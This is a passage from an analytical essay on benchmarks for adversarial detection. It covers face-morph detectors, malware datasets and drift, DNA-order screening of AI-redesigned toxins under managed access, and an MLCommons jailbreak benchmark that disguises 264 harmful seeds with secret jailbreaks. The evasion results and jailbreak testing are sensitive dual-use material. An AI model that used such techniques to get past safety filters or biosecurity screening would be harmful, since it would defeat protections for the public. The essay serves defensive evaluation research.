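Later additions came from another EU project, iMARS. One set reuses the genuine photos from 2020 but adds morphs from 16 algorithms, so any difference in a detector's results between the two sets comes from the morphs rather than the people. A "hard" version includes only morphs that three commercial face recognition systems matched to both people in all ten live photos of each. In the single-photo test, 6,522 of the 25,200 morphs, about a quarter, met this criterion.

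### Relying on the evaluator

A sealed set stays current only if its owner keeps adding to it. In August 2026, the University of Bologna's *Differential Morph Attack Detection* page listed no sets newer than those Pellegrini had described in January 2024. Another EU project, EINSTEIN, also supports the platform, according to its *Benchmarking and Datasets* page, but no set listed there by Bologna carries EINSTEIN's name. Meanwhile, researchers keep inventing morphing methods, including one introduced in *Arc2Morph* in February 2026.

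NIST has continued to add morphs, but sometimes slowly. Raja and colleagues list a 2018 study that made 1,000 morphs with a GAN. The sets in NIST's July 2020 report had no GAN morphs, but NIST had added some, made with MIPGAN-II, by November 2022. The delay was between two and four years. Some delay is reasonable, since an evaluator has to find out which new methods work well enough to matter. But during that time a detector's score did not measure how well it caught GAN morphs, and a passport office could easily have missed the omission.

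The evaluator also chooses which attacks to include. NIST has drawn on morphs from universities and government laboratories in several countries, so it depends less on its own ideas. It still can't know whether its mix of methods resembles what criminals use, because nobody has a representative collection of real morphs. An international standard from 2025 at least offers a way to choose additions by how dangerous they are. It recommends a measure called Morphing Attack Potential, which records how many face recognition systems a morph can fool, and with how many different photos of the two people it combines. *Arc2Morph* uses this measure to compare its morphs with older ones.

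Both platforms are static tests, so neither measures the effect of adaptive attacks.

Outsiders can check very little of this. They can't search the images for accidental clues, as Abbasi and colleagues did with the AgentDrift records. The Bologna team resized its genuine photos so that a detector couldn't recognise morphs by their dimensions, but outsiders have to trust that no other clues remain. More detailed reporting helps. The odd result on Bologna's source photos is visible only because NIST published separate false detection rates for those photos and the mugshots.

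Bologna has a further problem, which is that developers decide whether to publish their results. By January 2024 the platform had evaluated 282 comparison-based entries and 174 single-photo entries, but only 30 and 19 of those results, respectively, were public. Many of the others were probably trial runs or early versions. Still, a developer can submit to most of the sets every 15 days, or about 24 times a year, and publish only the best score. NIST's 2019 draft, by contrast, reported on every detector submitted up to then.

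Bologna accepts software in NIST's format, so a developer can run the same detector on both collections and see whether one that scores well on the first also scores well on the second. A passport office considering that detector could ask for both results, separated by morphing method.

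## Malware datasets and their loss of accuracy over time

Malware is software written to do harm, such as a program that steals passwords or locks its victim's files. It is a useful comparison because real criminals produce the attacks, so benchmark makers have no generator to publish or withhold. They instead refresh their tests by collecting new files, much as Deepfake-Eval-2024 collected fakes from social media. Collecting malware is easier because people upload huge numbers of suspicious files to VirusTotal, a service that scans each one with about 70 antivirus products.

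Benchmark makers usually restrict access to the program files themselves. Live malware is dangerous to distribute, and harmless programs often belong to companies that haven't agreed to share them.

### Features without files

The security company Endgame released EMBER, the best-known malware dataset, in 2018. It contains features of 1.1 million Windows programs rather than the programs themselves, so researchers can train a detector without handling live malware. The features are numbers that summarise a file, such as its size, how often each byte value occurs, which system functions it uses and how many web addresses it contains. The second version of the format has 2,381 numbers per file.

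Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) introduced EMBER2024, a successor to the EMBER dataset that describes each file with 2,568 numbers. The team includes creators of the original, who report that they are "still legally unable to provide benign files".

Features are enough to compare detectors that use them, but they rule out other research. Researchers can't add a new feature to an old dataset without finding the original programs. For example, they would need those programs to add the digital signature details introduced in EMBER2024 to the 2018 data. They also can't use features to test a commercial antivirus product, or a detector that reads the raw file or watches the program run.

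Tests of evasion can be inaccurate too, because an attacker has to change a working program, while a researcher who alters a list of features may end up with feature values that no working program could produce. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) call this the inverse mapping problem in *REPLICANT*.

Some collections offer the files themselves. SOREL-20M includes disarmed malware, and VirusShare has more than 41 million malicious files but no harmless ones. AndroZoo gives approved academics both malicious and harmless Android apps, which is a form of managed access.

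### Why a random split hides ageing

In *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026) list several reasons why malware changes: new functions and bug fixes, changes in programming tools, and deliberate disguises such as encryption. New families, or groups of related programs, also appear. These changes are called concept drift, and a detector trained on last year's files may not recognise the new malware.

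Researchers can easily miss the problem if they split their data at random. Suppose a new malware family appears in March 2016 and has 100 variants by December. If a researcher pools files from 2014 to 2016 and sets aside a random tenth for testing, about 90 of the variants go into the training data and 10 into the test set, where the detector recognises them easily. A real detector trained at the end of 2014 would have seen none of the 100 variants.

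*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how malware detectors lose accuracy over time, using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. It applied a rule from earlier work that every training file must predate every test file. With random splits, the detector DREBIN had an F1 of 0.91 and MaMaDroid had 0.83. When they were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016, DREBIN fell to 0.58 and MaMaDroid to 0.32.

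TESSERACT adds two rules. The malware and the harmless apps must come from the same period, or a detector may simply learn to tell old apps from new ones. The test must also contain a realistic share of malware, which the team put at 10% for Android. When malware made up 90% of both the training and test data, MaMaDroid scored 0.96 on the same time-ordered split and DREBIN 0.94. But a program that called every app malware would score about 0.95 on that test:

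2 × 0.9 × 1 / (0.9 + 1) ≈ 0.95

Enforcing the rules also changed which detector looked best. MaMaDroid had the highest published score, up to 0.99 in a test with 86% malware, but did worst over the two years. A neural network using DREBIN's features did best, averaging 0.64.

### LAMDA: Android malware from 2013 to 2025

Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, studied drift over a much longer period. Their dataset contains 1,008,381 Android apps from AndroZoo and covers 2013 to 2025, except for 2015, when the archive had no usable entries. They trained four detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year as a same-period test. The near test covers 2016 and 2017, and the far test covers 2018 to 2025. The detector with the best same-period score, LightGBM, combines many small decision trees:

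| Test | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same period | 0.975 | 1.74% | 2.69% |
| Near | 0.595 | 50.51% | 1.85% |
| Far | 0.472 | 64.10% | 1.30% |

The detector eventually missed most malware, but its false alarms also became slightly less frequent. A company that judged it by customers' complaints about blocked apps would have thought it was improving.

The detector lost accuracy because the team trained it once and never updated it. Restricted files can't explain this decline, since approved academics can download the apps from AndroZoo.

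The decline was uneven. F1 dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, was higher from 2019 to 2022 than in 2018, and dropped again between 2023 and 2024. Some of that pattern may come from changes in the dataset's share of malware. The team wanted equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps each year but found too little malware in 2017, 2023, 2024 and 2025. When malware is scarcer, F1 falls even if the detector catches the same share of it. Scarcity doesn't affect the miss rate in this way, so the overall decline is real.

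The same-period score is probably a little too high because the apps from December 2013 are older than all the training data from 2014, which breaks TESSERACT's rule.

### Same years, different scores

Two datasets can follow all of TESSERACT's rules, cover the same years and still give different results. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) compared two such Android datasets, APIGraph and Transcendent, over 2014 to 2018 in *Beyond the TESSERACT*. For each pair of consecutive years, they trained five detectors on the first year and tested them on the second. All five had a higher average score on APIGraph. DREBIN, for example, averaged 0.88 on APIGraph and 0.72 on Transcendent.

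One reason is that APIGraph took almost all its harmless apps from Google Play and most of its malware from VirusShare. To see how much this could matter, the team built a dataset with harmless apps from one group of app stores and malware from another. The detector HCC scored 0.936 on it. When the team swapped the two groups in the test data, HCC scored 0.076, because it had mostly learned to recognise which stores the apps came from.

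Test results also depend on how malware is labelled. Researchers usually call an app malware if enough of VirusTotal's antivirus products flag it. APIGraph required 15 products and Transcendent 4, while Chow and colleagues recommend 2. A high threshold leaves out malware that few products recognise, which makes the test easier. McFadden and colleagues found that raising the threshold from 2 products to 4 cut the share of 2022 malware that detectors missed from 63.8% to 46.9%.

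Chow and colleagues surveyed 42 Android datasets and found that 40 broke at least three of the five recommendations the researchers make. They also argue that LAMDA doesn't fix these biases. LAMDA is therefore good evidence that detectors that aren't updated get much worse, but weaker evidence of how fast.

### EMBER2024 and its challenge set

EMBER2024 contains 3,238,315 files first submitted to VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. They include Windows, Android and Linux programs and PDF documents. Files from the first 52 weeks form the training set, and those from the last 12 weeks form the test set.

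The team waited at least 90 days before finalizing each label, to give antivirus vendors time to update their products. It labelled a file harmless if no product flagged it and malicious if at least five unrelated products did, and discarded the rest.

A LightGBM detector caught 94.48% of the malware in the ordinary test at a 1% false positive rate. A separate challenge set contains 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal missed at first. The area under the precision-recall curve (PR AUC) was 0.9971 on the ordinary test and 0.5722 on the challenge set. PR AUC averages the share of alarms that are correct as the detector is adjusted to catch more malware.

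That comparison exaggerates the difference because PR AUC depends on the share of malware in the test. Half the files in the ordinary test are malicious, but the team mixed the challenge files with 303,000 harmless ones, so only about 2% of that test is malware. Guessing would give a PR AUC of about 0.5 on the ordinary test and 0.02 on the challenge test. ROC AUC, which doesn't depend on the share of malware, fell from 0.9969 to 0.9542. The chance of ranking a random malicious file below a random harmless one therefore rose from 0.3% to 4.6%, about a fifteenfold increase, so the challenge files are still far harder to detect.

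The challenge files come from all 64 weeks, including the 52 that supplied the training data, so age doesn't explain their difficulty. Even on the day the benchmark came out, a user who saw only the 94.48% could have been misled about protection against evasive malware.

Even the challenge set leaves out the most evasive malware, because it contains only files that antivirus products eventually caught. A malicious file that they never flagged would count as harmless. *AndroTruth* (2025), an Android dataset based on technical experts' reports, includes samples of the Gigabud family that no antivirus product flagged.

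Joyce and colleagues found that their detectors held up well over the 12 weeks of the test. They think the detectors recognise new versions of known families but have more trouble with new families. On the 2,709 test files from 75 families absent from the training data, the PR AUC was 0.8992. Malware made up less than 1% of that test, so the score is fairly good. It is also much better than the score on the challenge set. The detectors seem to have had less trouble with unfamiliar families than with whatever let the challenge files evade antivirus products.

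Twelve weeks is too short to show whether EMBER2024's detectors will lose as much accuracy over time as LAMDA's. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (Alharbi and Syed, 2026) cites an Android detector whose F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.76 in six months, but Windows malware may change at a different rate.

### Repeating the collection

Joyce and colleagues expect EMBER2024 to become outdated, so they published the code for building it. The code fetches VirusTotal reports, labels the files, removes near-duplicates, selects a set number of the remaining files and downloads them.

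Publishing code that collects current malware, as EMBER2024 does, keeps a benchmark up to date better than publishing an attack generator. EMBER2024's code collects the malware criminals are using when someone runs it, whereas somebody has to add new language models to RAID's public code.

Anyone can read the method, but the code requires access to VirusTotal, which is the main obstacle. Joyce and colleagues note that independent researchers may not be able to afford commercial malware feeds.

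Researchers with their own supply of files would still need reliable dates. In *Trouble With Time*, Raff and Kapoor (2026) tested whether they could do without VirusTotal's record of when it first received each file. A Windows program contains a build date, but nothing ensures that it is accurate, and harmless programs have unreliable dates about as often as malicious ones. They trained several kinds of model to estimate that first-received date from the file itself. The models' errors spanned a substantial part of EMBER2024's collection period, and none could put the files in a useful chronological order. Without outside dates, a researcher can't be sure of following TESSERACT's rule.

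VirusTotal dates a file from its first upload, which can come long after the file began circulating. Raff and Kapoor, who work for the security company CrowdStrike, know of samples that had existed for months or years without reaching VirusTotal or any similar service. A test file that looks new may therefore be older than some of the training data.

Careful labelling also takes time. With a 90-day wait for labels, even a continuously updated benchmark would be three months behind. EMBER2024 appeared at a conference in August 2025, almost eight months after its last file.

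Resampling apps from a past period doesn't recreate the old benchmark. Chow and colleagues sampled apps dated 2014 to 2018 from AndroZoo as it stood in 2019 and again as it stood in 2025. In the 2025 samples, more of the malware from 2017 and 2018 belonged to families already present in 2014, which should make the test easier. They attribute the change to old malware reappearing later, and their industry partners confirmed that malware can still circulate years after it first appears. An old test set therefore keeps some value, because a detector that missed the malware of 2018 would still let in real attacks.

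### How long people keep using an old benchmark

When Joyce and colleagues wrote their paper, the newest large dataset with both malicious and harmless files was about six years old. By then, other papers had cited the original EMBER dataset more than 600 times, and teachers were using it in courses from high school to graduate school. That count overstates how often it was used as a benchmark, because about a fifth of the citing papers were surveys. But researchers had few alternatives, and many probably knew the data was old.

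The old format was also becoming harder to use because its software depends on outdated versions of another program, which are increasingly awkward to install. Researchers could therefore have trouble converting new files into the old features.

Researchers were still using EMBER's older features in 2026, when *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection* tested detectors that use the second version of the format. Detectors trained without ERMDS, a dataset with many deliberately obscured programs, did much worse on it. Adding ERMDS to the training data made detectors worse on SOREL-20M, so training on an unfamiliar kind of malware can reduce performance on other datasets.

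*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) measured evasion with a detector trained on EMBER's 2018 data. The detector caught 42.1% of the malware in one newer collection and 73.4% in another. The original EMBER model had caught more than 98.2% of malware on its own test, with a false positive rate below 1%. The newer collections draw on different sources, so age isn't the only possible explanation for the gap.

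The study's main result is hard to interpret because the detector was so weak. Košťál and Jureček used five attack generators to disguise the malware, and 98.35% of the disguised files from the first collection got past the detector. But the detector had already missed 57.9% of the originals in that collection, so the disguises account for only part of the 98.35%. The researchers published the detector's scores before and after the changes, so others can separate the two effects.

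They also published the disguised files. The code for one of the five generators isn't public, but its developers supplied it on request.

### REPLICANT: ageing and evasion together

Most studies measure either drift or deliberate evasion. McFadden and colleagues measured both, using Android apps from 2021 to 2024 sampled as Chow's team recommends. Their program, REPLICANT, learns to alter malware so that a detector classifies it as harmless. They allowed it 20 tries per file and counted only malware that every detector had caught before the changes.

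The older the detector, the more often REPLICANT succeeded:

| Age of the malware tested | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Same year as the detector's training data | 70.0% |
| One year later | 78.7% |
| Two years later | 89.4% |
| Three years later | 95.4% |

These figures exclude malware that the detectors missed even without REPLICANT. Ageing therefore made the detectors miss more malware outright and also made them easier to evade with malware they would otherwise have caught.

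The team then compared five ways of maintaining seven detectors over three years. REPLICANT learned its attacks at the start and didn't change them. One version had full access to the detector while it was learning, and the other practised on a substitute. These are averages over the three years:

| Maintenance | F1 | Attack success, full access | Attack success, substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.267 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
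| Monthly retraining on new samples | 0.498 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Training against evasion, at the start only | 0.295 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Training against evasion, then monthly retraining | 0.479 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Training against evasion, then monthly retraining that includes disguised new malware | 0.490 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Monthly retraining almost doubled F1 but barely hindered the attacker, because the new samples didn't include malware that REPLICANT had disguised. Training against evasion stopped nearly all the attacks, but the detector learned only from old malware and disguised versions of it, so it performed poorly under drift. Subsequent monthly retraining on ordinary samples removed some of that protection. Adding disguised versions of the new malware each month preserved nearly all of the protection.

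Without maintenance, the seven detectors had an average F1 of 0.80 in their first month. None of the five maintenance approaches kept the three-year average above 0.50. The earlier *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the 2018 study, also reports that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time.

The lowest attack success rates also depend on the attacker gaining no new techniques. With full access to detectors trained against evasion, REPLICANT succeeded 9.9% of the time in a separate test. Another test used detectors trained against only half of the changes REPLICANT could make. The attack success rate was 8.7% when REPLICANT was limited to that half and 91.3% when it could use all the changes.

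This last result is the best argument in malware research for giving defenders access to attack tools. Defenders can keep up with drift by collecting samples, but those samples show only what criminals have already done. To prepare for changes criminals haven't yet made, defenders need a tool that can produce them, perhaps provided through managed access.

### Has AI-written malware changed detection rates?

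The figures in circulation are not enough to answer this question. The survey *Large Language Models (LLMs) and Generative AI in Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2026) gives estimates in which the share of malware made with help from language models rises from 2% in 2021 to a projected 50% in 2025. The 2021 share would mean about 1.7 million files in the year before ChatGPT came out, which is hard to believe. The estimates also cover only malware that security products detected, so they don't show how much the products missed.

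A useful test would compare detection rates, at the same false positive rate, for dated samples known to be AI-written and similar samples written by people. EMBER2024 can't support this comparison because its labels cover a file's family, behaviour and disguise, among other things, but not whether a language model helped to write it. Its collection also ended in December 2024.

Defenders also use language models. *Trident* (2026) describes a system in which a model writes malware detection rules and a checking step discards any rule that flags harmless files in the training data.

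LAMDA's data runs into 2025, and F1 on it dropped between 2023 and 2024, but AI may not be the cause. F1 also dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, long before criminals could have used generative AI, and malware was unusually scarce in the dataset after both drops.

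## DNA-order screening and the restricted Paraphrase Project data

A biologist who wants to study a protein usually orders the DNA that encodes it from a company that makes DNA on request. Many of these suppliers check both the customer and the ordered sequence to avoid selling someone the gene for a dangerous toxin. Researchers can test the sequence-checking software much as they test a malware detector, except that they have almost no real attacks to collect. Twist Bioscience, a large supplier, referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years, according to Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025). Anyone who wants to know how the software would handle an AI-designed toxin therefore has to generate examples, which might also help someone make such a toxin.

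### How suppliers screen orders

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. Their sequence largely determines the shape the chain folds into, and that shape largely determines what the protein does. Screening software compares each DNA order with a database of "sequences of concern", most of them from controlled pathogens and toxins. Under the usual rule, described in *Beyond sequence similarity* (Abel, Alexanian and colleagues, 2026), the software flags an order for expert review if its closest match is a sequence of concern. Otherwise the supplier can clear it.

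Under this rule, the software flags some harmless genes because they come from a regulated organism, and it can miss a hazardous protein whose sequence doesn't resemble anything in the database.

Suppliers have had to adapt their screening methods before, when biologists began rewriting genes so that cells would make a protein more efficiently. This changed the DNA but not the protein. Tessa Alexanian of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, said on a Microsoft Research podcast in October 2025 that everyone in the industry then had to start comparing proteins as well as DNA. AI design tools create a harder problem because they can also change the protein's sequence in ways intended to preserve its shape.

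### 72 proteins and about 76,000 variants

In October 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used open-source AI tools to redesign the toxin ricin on a computer. They produced thousands of variants and asked two DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, to check the variants with their screening software. Almost all passed without being flagged. The work became known as the Paraphrase Project because the redesigned proteins are like sentences reworded to keep the same meaning.

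Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) published the full study in *Science* as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. They extended the test to 62 toxins and 10 viral proteins and found that screening software could not reliably detect the redesigned versions. Patches then greatly improved detection. Science News reports roughly 76,000 variants in *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*.

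Four screening programs took part. At first, two did fairly well, one had mixed results and one let most variants through, according to Schneier's *The AI-Designed Bioweapon Arms Race*. The developers of three of the programs then updated their software. The first two rates below come from Ticong's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (2025), and the third comes from the project's December 2024 preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues.

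| Variants screened | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| All, by one program before the patches | about 23% |
| All, average after the patches | 72% |
| Those judged more likely to work, average after the patches | 97% |

The 23% figure describes one weak program and the 72% figure is an average, so the rise between them does not measure the effect of the patches.

The 72% and 97% figures differ in which variants count as attacks. The team used computer predictions to identify the variants more likely to keep the original protein's function. Many of the others probably wouldn't fold properly, and letting a useless protein through does no harm. The 97% is therefore the better measure of security, but it is easy to misquote. Science News reported that the software missed about 3% of variants, without explaining that this applied only to those judged more likely to function. Of all 76,000 variants,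 the average program missed 28%, or about 21,000.

The 97% also relies on predictions that nobody has checked on the toxins themselves, because the team made none of these proteins. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that laboratory tests would be an important check, but that treaties against biological weapons might rule them out. The team can't be sure which of its samples are attacks, whereas the makers of the other benchmarks know which of theirs are morphs.

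Wittmann told the podcast that the team moved beyond ricin to avoid overfitting to a single example. Testing 72 proteins showed that the patches worked on more than one toxin. But the variants came from the same design tools that had exposed the weakness, so the 97% detection rate does not measure how well the patched software would detect the output of other tools.

### Patching before publishing

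The team treated its discovery like a "zero-day", a software flaw that attackers could exploit before defenders know about it. Security researchers usually keep such a flaw secret until a patch is ready. According to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon*, a White House biosecurity official who had read the ricin results told Horvitz, "You probably don't want to distribute this."

Wittmann says the major screening platforms had a first fix within a week or two. Broader patches took longer to develop and test. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes ten months of confidential work with suppliers, biosecurity organisations and policymakers. Around July 2024, the team explained the flaw and the patches to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that had more than 40 members in 10 countries by late 2025. Its members had about five months to update their software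 before the preprint came out, and well over a year before the *Science* paper.

The project's clearest success is that the developers of the screening software, who most needed the attack samples, worked with them long before publication. Withholding the data from the public therefore did not disadvantage them.

Patches can't help a supplier that doesn't screen its orders, and Ticong notes that some don't. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030, which are for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. These goals concern what suppliers do in practice, whereas the 97% comes from running four programs on a prepared set of files. A government that read the 97% as the share of dangerous orders the industry would stop would be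 badly misled, even if the test set were new.

Regulation has so far closed only part of this gap. Screening began as a voluntary practice and has gradually moved into US executive policy and proposed laws (Hopkins, 2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*). The latest US policy covers federally funded science but not other buyers, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit.

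### How IBBIS controls access

Publishing the study took much longer than fixing the software. Government agencies and biosecurity experts gave the team conflicting advice. Some wanted everything published to help people build defences, while others wanted to keep the details from anyone who might misuse them. Wittmann estimates that the team spent a year and a half to two years deciding what to release and how.

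The Tech reports that Science rejected the first submission because its description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work. Horvitz was not surprised, since the team wanted to prevent bad actors from reproducing it. He told the podcast that the peer reviewers had asked for some of the sensitive details. The team then proposed managed access, and the journal agreed. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed such an arrangement for hazardous information. The final paper also included a lot that the preprint had left out.

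IBBIS holds the restricted material in three tiers. Alexanian explained how each might help someone who wanted to do harm:

- The redesigned protein sequences might save that person some work.
- The sequences together with the screening results would help more, because they show which variants the software missed.
- The code would provide the whole process ready to run.

Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and an expert committee reviews each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. Alexanian said that most people with a recognisable institution and a good reason should qualify, and that anyone IBBIS rejects will receive the reasons and can challenge them. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme indefinitely. The rules also allow IBBIS to release material once it is no longer dangerous, and another organisation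 to take over if IBBIS closes. The scheme has no fixed date for opening the data, unlike Deepfake-Eval-2024, which has one in May 2027.

This arrangement partly addresses the reviewers' objection, because approved scientists can rerun the study and look for mistakes. Other readers still have to trust the results, and the non-disclosure terms could make it hard for a critic to publish evidence of an error.

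How well the scheme works depends on how many independent researchers get access. Microsoft's October 2025 accounts describe the rules, but neither they nor the team's July 2026 follow-up gives the number of applications or approvals. The follow-up isn't an independent check, because all 12 of the Science paper's authors are among its 13. They include people who develop screening software and people whose companies use it.

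### Shorter pieces of the same sequences

The follow-up study tested whether the patched software still works on pieces of a gene. A short piece gives the software less to compare, and someone could order pieces and assemble them later. Under a 2024 US government framework, screening software should recognise dangerous sequences as short as 200 nucleotides (letters of DNA). The framework recommends lowering this to 50 by October 2026.

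*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) used 5,505 sequences from the original study, most of them AI-redesigned variants and the rest the natural proteins they were based on. It also used 1,036 harmless sequences to measure false alarms. The researchers split every sequence into pieces of various lengths and ran the pieces through the four patched programs. A sequence counted as flagged if the program flagged any of its pieces.

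Without further changes, two programs screened pieces down to about 50 nucleotides about as well as whole sequences. A third missed too many dangerous sequences, especially when the pieces were short. The fourth raised too many false alarms at every length. Newer versions of the third and fourth programs did better. Their developers made some of the upgrades before seeing the results and others in response to them, so part of the improvement may come from tuning to this test.

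The study scores each program with Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines missed attacks and false alarms into one number. It is 1 if every answer is right, 0 if the answers are no better than chance and −1 if every answer is wrong. At 50 nucleotides, the four programs ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8. Three invented programs, tested on the same numbers of dangerous and harmless sequences, show what such scores can mean:

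| Dangerous sequences caught | Harmless sequences wrongly flagged | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 0.80 |
| 95% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 68% | 0% | 0.50 |

The last two have the same score, but one would overwhelm a supplier's staff with harmless orders, while the other would let almost a third of the dangerous sequences through.

A supplier also can't use the paper to choose a product, because it identifies the programs only by number. There is a good reason for this, since naming the weakest program could help malicious customers find out which suppliers might let an order through, and one of Sentinel Bio's goals is to make that difficult. But the anonymity also protects a poor product from losing customers.

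### What old variants can and cannot show

The team selected variants for the fragment test only if at least three of the four programs had flagged them in the original study. This makes sense for testing the effect of shortening a variant, because if the software had already missed the whole variant, missing its fragments would reveal little. But it means the results are not detection rates for AI-designed toxins in general.

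The selection probably removed few variants, although they were the hardest ones to detect. Suppose that the team applied the rule to the patched programs' results, and that each program missed an average of 3% of the likely working variants. The four miss rates then add up to 12 percentage points. At least two programs had missed each excluded variant, so the excluded variants can make up at most half of that:

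4 × 3% ÷ 2 = 6%

Wittmann and colleagues also report that the programs flagged the sampled variants and the wider group of likely working variants at similar rates.

The age of the design tools is a bigger limitation. James Diggans, head of biosecurity at Twist Bioscience and an author of both studies, told the podcast in October 2025 that the tools behind the variants were already two years old. He wanted someone to repeat the study every six months to see whether the defences were keeping up. The follow-up, nine months later, was a static test that reused the old variants. It is good evidence that the patches still work on shorter pieces of those variants, but no evidence about variants from a design tool released in 2025 or 2026.

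Secrecy did not cause this. The team had its own code and could have generated new variants with newer tools, but it was studying a different question and already had a suitable set of sequences.

Ikonomova and colleagues, a group that included Wittmann, tested the redesign process in the laboratory on harmless proteins. Wittmann and colleagues take the results as evidence that the tested design tools may not be good enough to produce a protein that still works and differs enough from the original to escape patched software. If that is true of toxins as well, many of the variants that alarmed the team in 2023 would have been useless to a poisoner. However, harmless proteins are an imperfect substitute for toxins, and the experiment covered only design tools that existed at the time.

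Wittmann and colleagues predict that similarity-based screening will become less effective as design tools improve, and that it will fail if those tools can produce working proteins that barely resemble natural ones. Alexanian said in 2025 that she still felt "the clock is ticking down" on the current approach.

Abel and colleagues propose screening for what a protein does as well as what it resembles. They would start with separate models, each built to rule out one harmful function, such as a particular way of poisoning a cell. Toxins are the easiest to start with because biologists understand them fairly well. Some current programs include elements of this approach, but Wittmann and colleagues reported in July 2026 that no system able to predict function in this way was ready for use.

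Training such models would require examples of dangerous variants, which creates the same release problem. Abel and colleagues propose letting only vetted developers see the most sensitive data. DNA suppliers could then receive the finished model, or send orders to an online service for screening, without seeing the examples.

### What restricting the pipeline achieves

The restriction can't stop attackers from improving, because the project used open-source design tools. A skilled group could assemble a similar process and use newer tools than Microsoft's team did. Jacob Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, which makes screening software, acknowledged this in Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*. He saw no point in trying to shut out people who were "already in the room", but no reason to open the door to everybody else.

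The restriction mainly slows down people who lack the skill or patience to rebuild the work. How much this matters is hard to estimate. Diggans thinks the number of people trying to misuse made-to-order DNA may be close to zero, so the restriction may never stop anyone. But a single successful misuse could do far more damage than a batch of fake news articles, so even a small reduction in the risk could be worth some inconvenience to researchers.

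The case for secrecy is probably strongest for the screening results. People can use public design tools to produce new variants, but not to find out which ones commercial screening software misses. The case for withholding the code is less clear. Experts can rebuild it, but a finished version would save a less skilled person a lot of work.

Full release would have advantages. New screening companies could test their products without applying for access, and academics could check the 97% figure and publish their results. More people could connect newer design tools to the code and test whether the patches still work. The Grover team's 2019 argument that defenders need strong generators applies well here because there are so few real attacks to learn from.

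But most of these benefits don't require giving the material to everyone. The main software developers already had the samples, and others can apply. Managed access therefore seems better than full release, as long as IBBIS approves legitimate applicants quickly and some of them publish independent tests. Approval figures would help show whether that is happening.

Repeating the test with new design tools would do more to keep it current than releasing the 2023 material. A trusted body could generate variants every six months, as Diggans suggests, run them through the screening programs, and publish only the detection rates, the false alarm rates and the design tools' release dates. NIST already does much the same with face morphs.

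Some developers now restrict the biology models themselves. NTI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic limit GPT-Rosalind and Claude Science, respectively, to trusted users. Restricting models could slow attackers in a way that restricting test data cannot, but only for new models that stay closed. The open-source tools that Horvitz and Wittmann used in 2023 are already in circulation.

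## The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark and its secret attack set

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make an AI system produce material that its safeguards would normally block. Researchers have published many jailbreaks, so MLCommons didn't need to invent any for the benchmark it released in October 2026. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* names the eight systems the consortium tested but keeps the twelve jailbreaks secret.

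### Asking plainly, then in disguise

The test starts from 264 harmful requests, called seeds, with 24 for each of eleven hazards such as violent crime, hate and privacy violations. MLCommons sent each system every seed unaltered, then sent versions disguised with the jailbreaks. It dropped one jailbreak from the results because of a problem with its automated judge, leaving eleven jailbreaks.

All eight systems have downloadable weights. MLCommons picked them mainly by monthly downloads on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models. Three have up to 31 billion parameters, and MLCommons classes the other five as large. It left out closed systems because their owners might keep the test prompts and because their terms of service may forbid this kind of testing. The results therefore don't cover the leading commercial chatbots.

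The judge, a group of language models, gives each response two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far it treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for how far it helps someone carry out the act. For most hazards, a response is classed as unsafe if either score is 2. For privacy and sexual content, only the second score counts.

The headline measure is the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = share of safe responses to plain requests − share of safe responses under attack

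Across all systems, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, so the gap is:

(100 − 11.08) − (100 − 18.65) = 88.92 − 81.35 = 7.57 percentage points

This average describes few of the systems well. The three smaller systems had a mean gap of about 21 points, which means that the five large ones must have averaged slightly below zero:

(8 × 7.57 − 3 × 21) ÷ 5 ≈ −0.5

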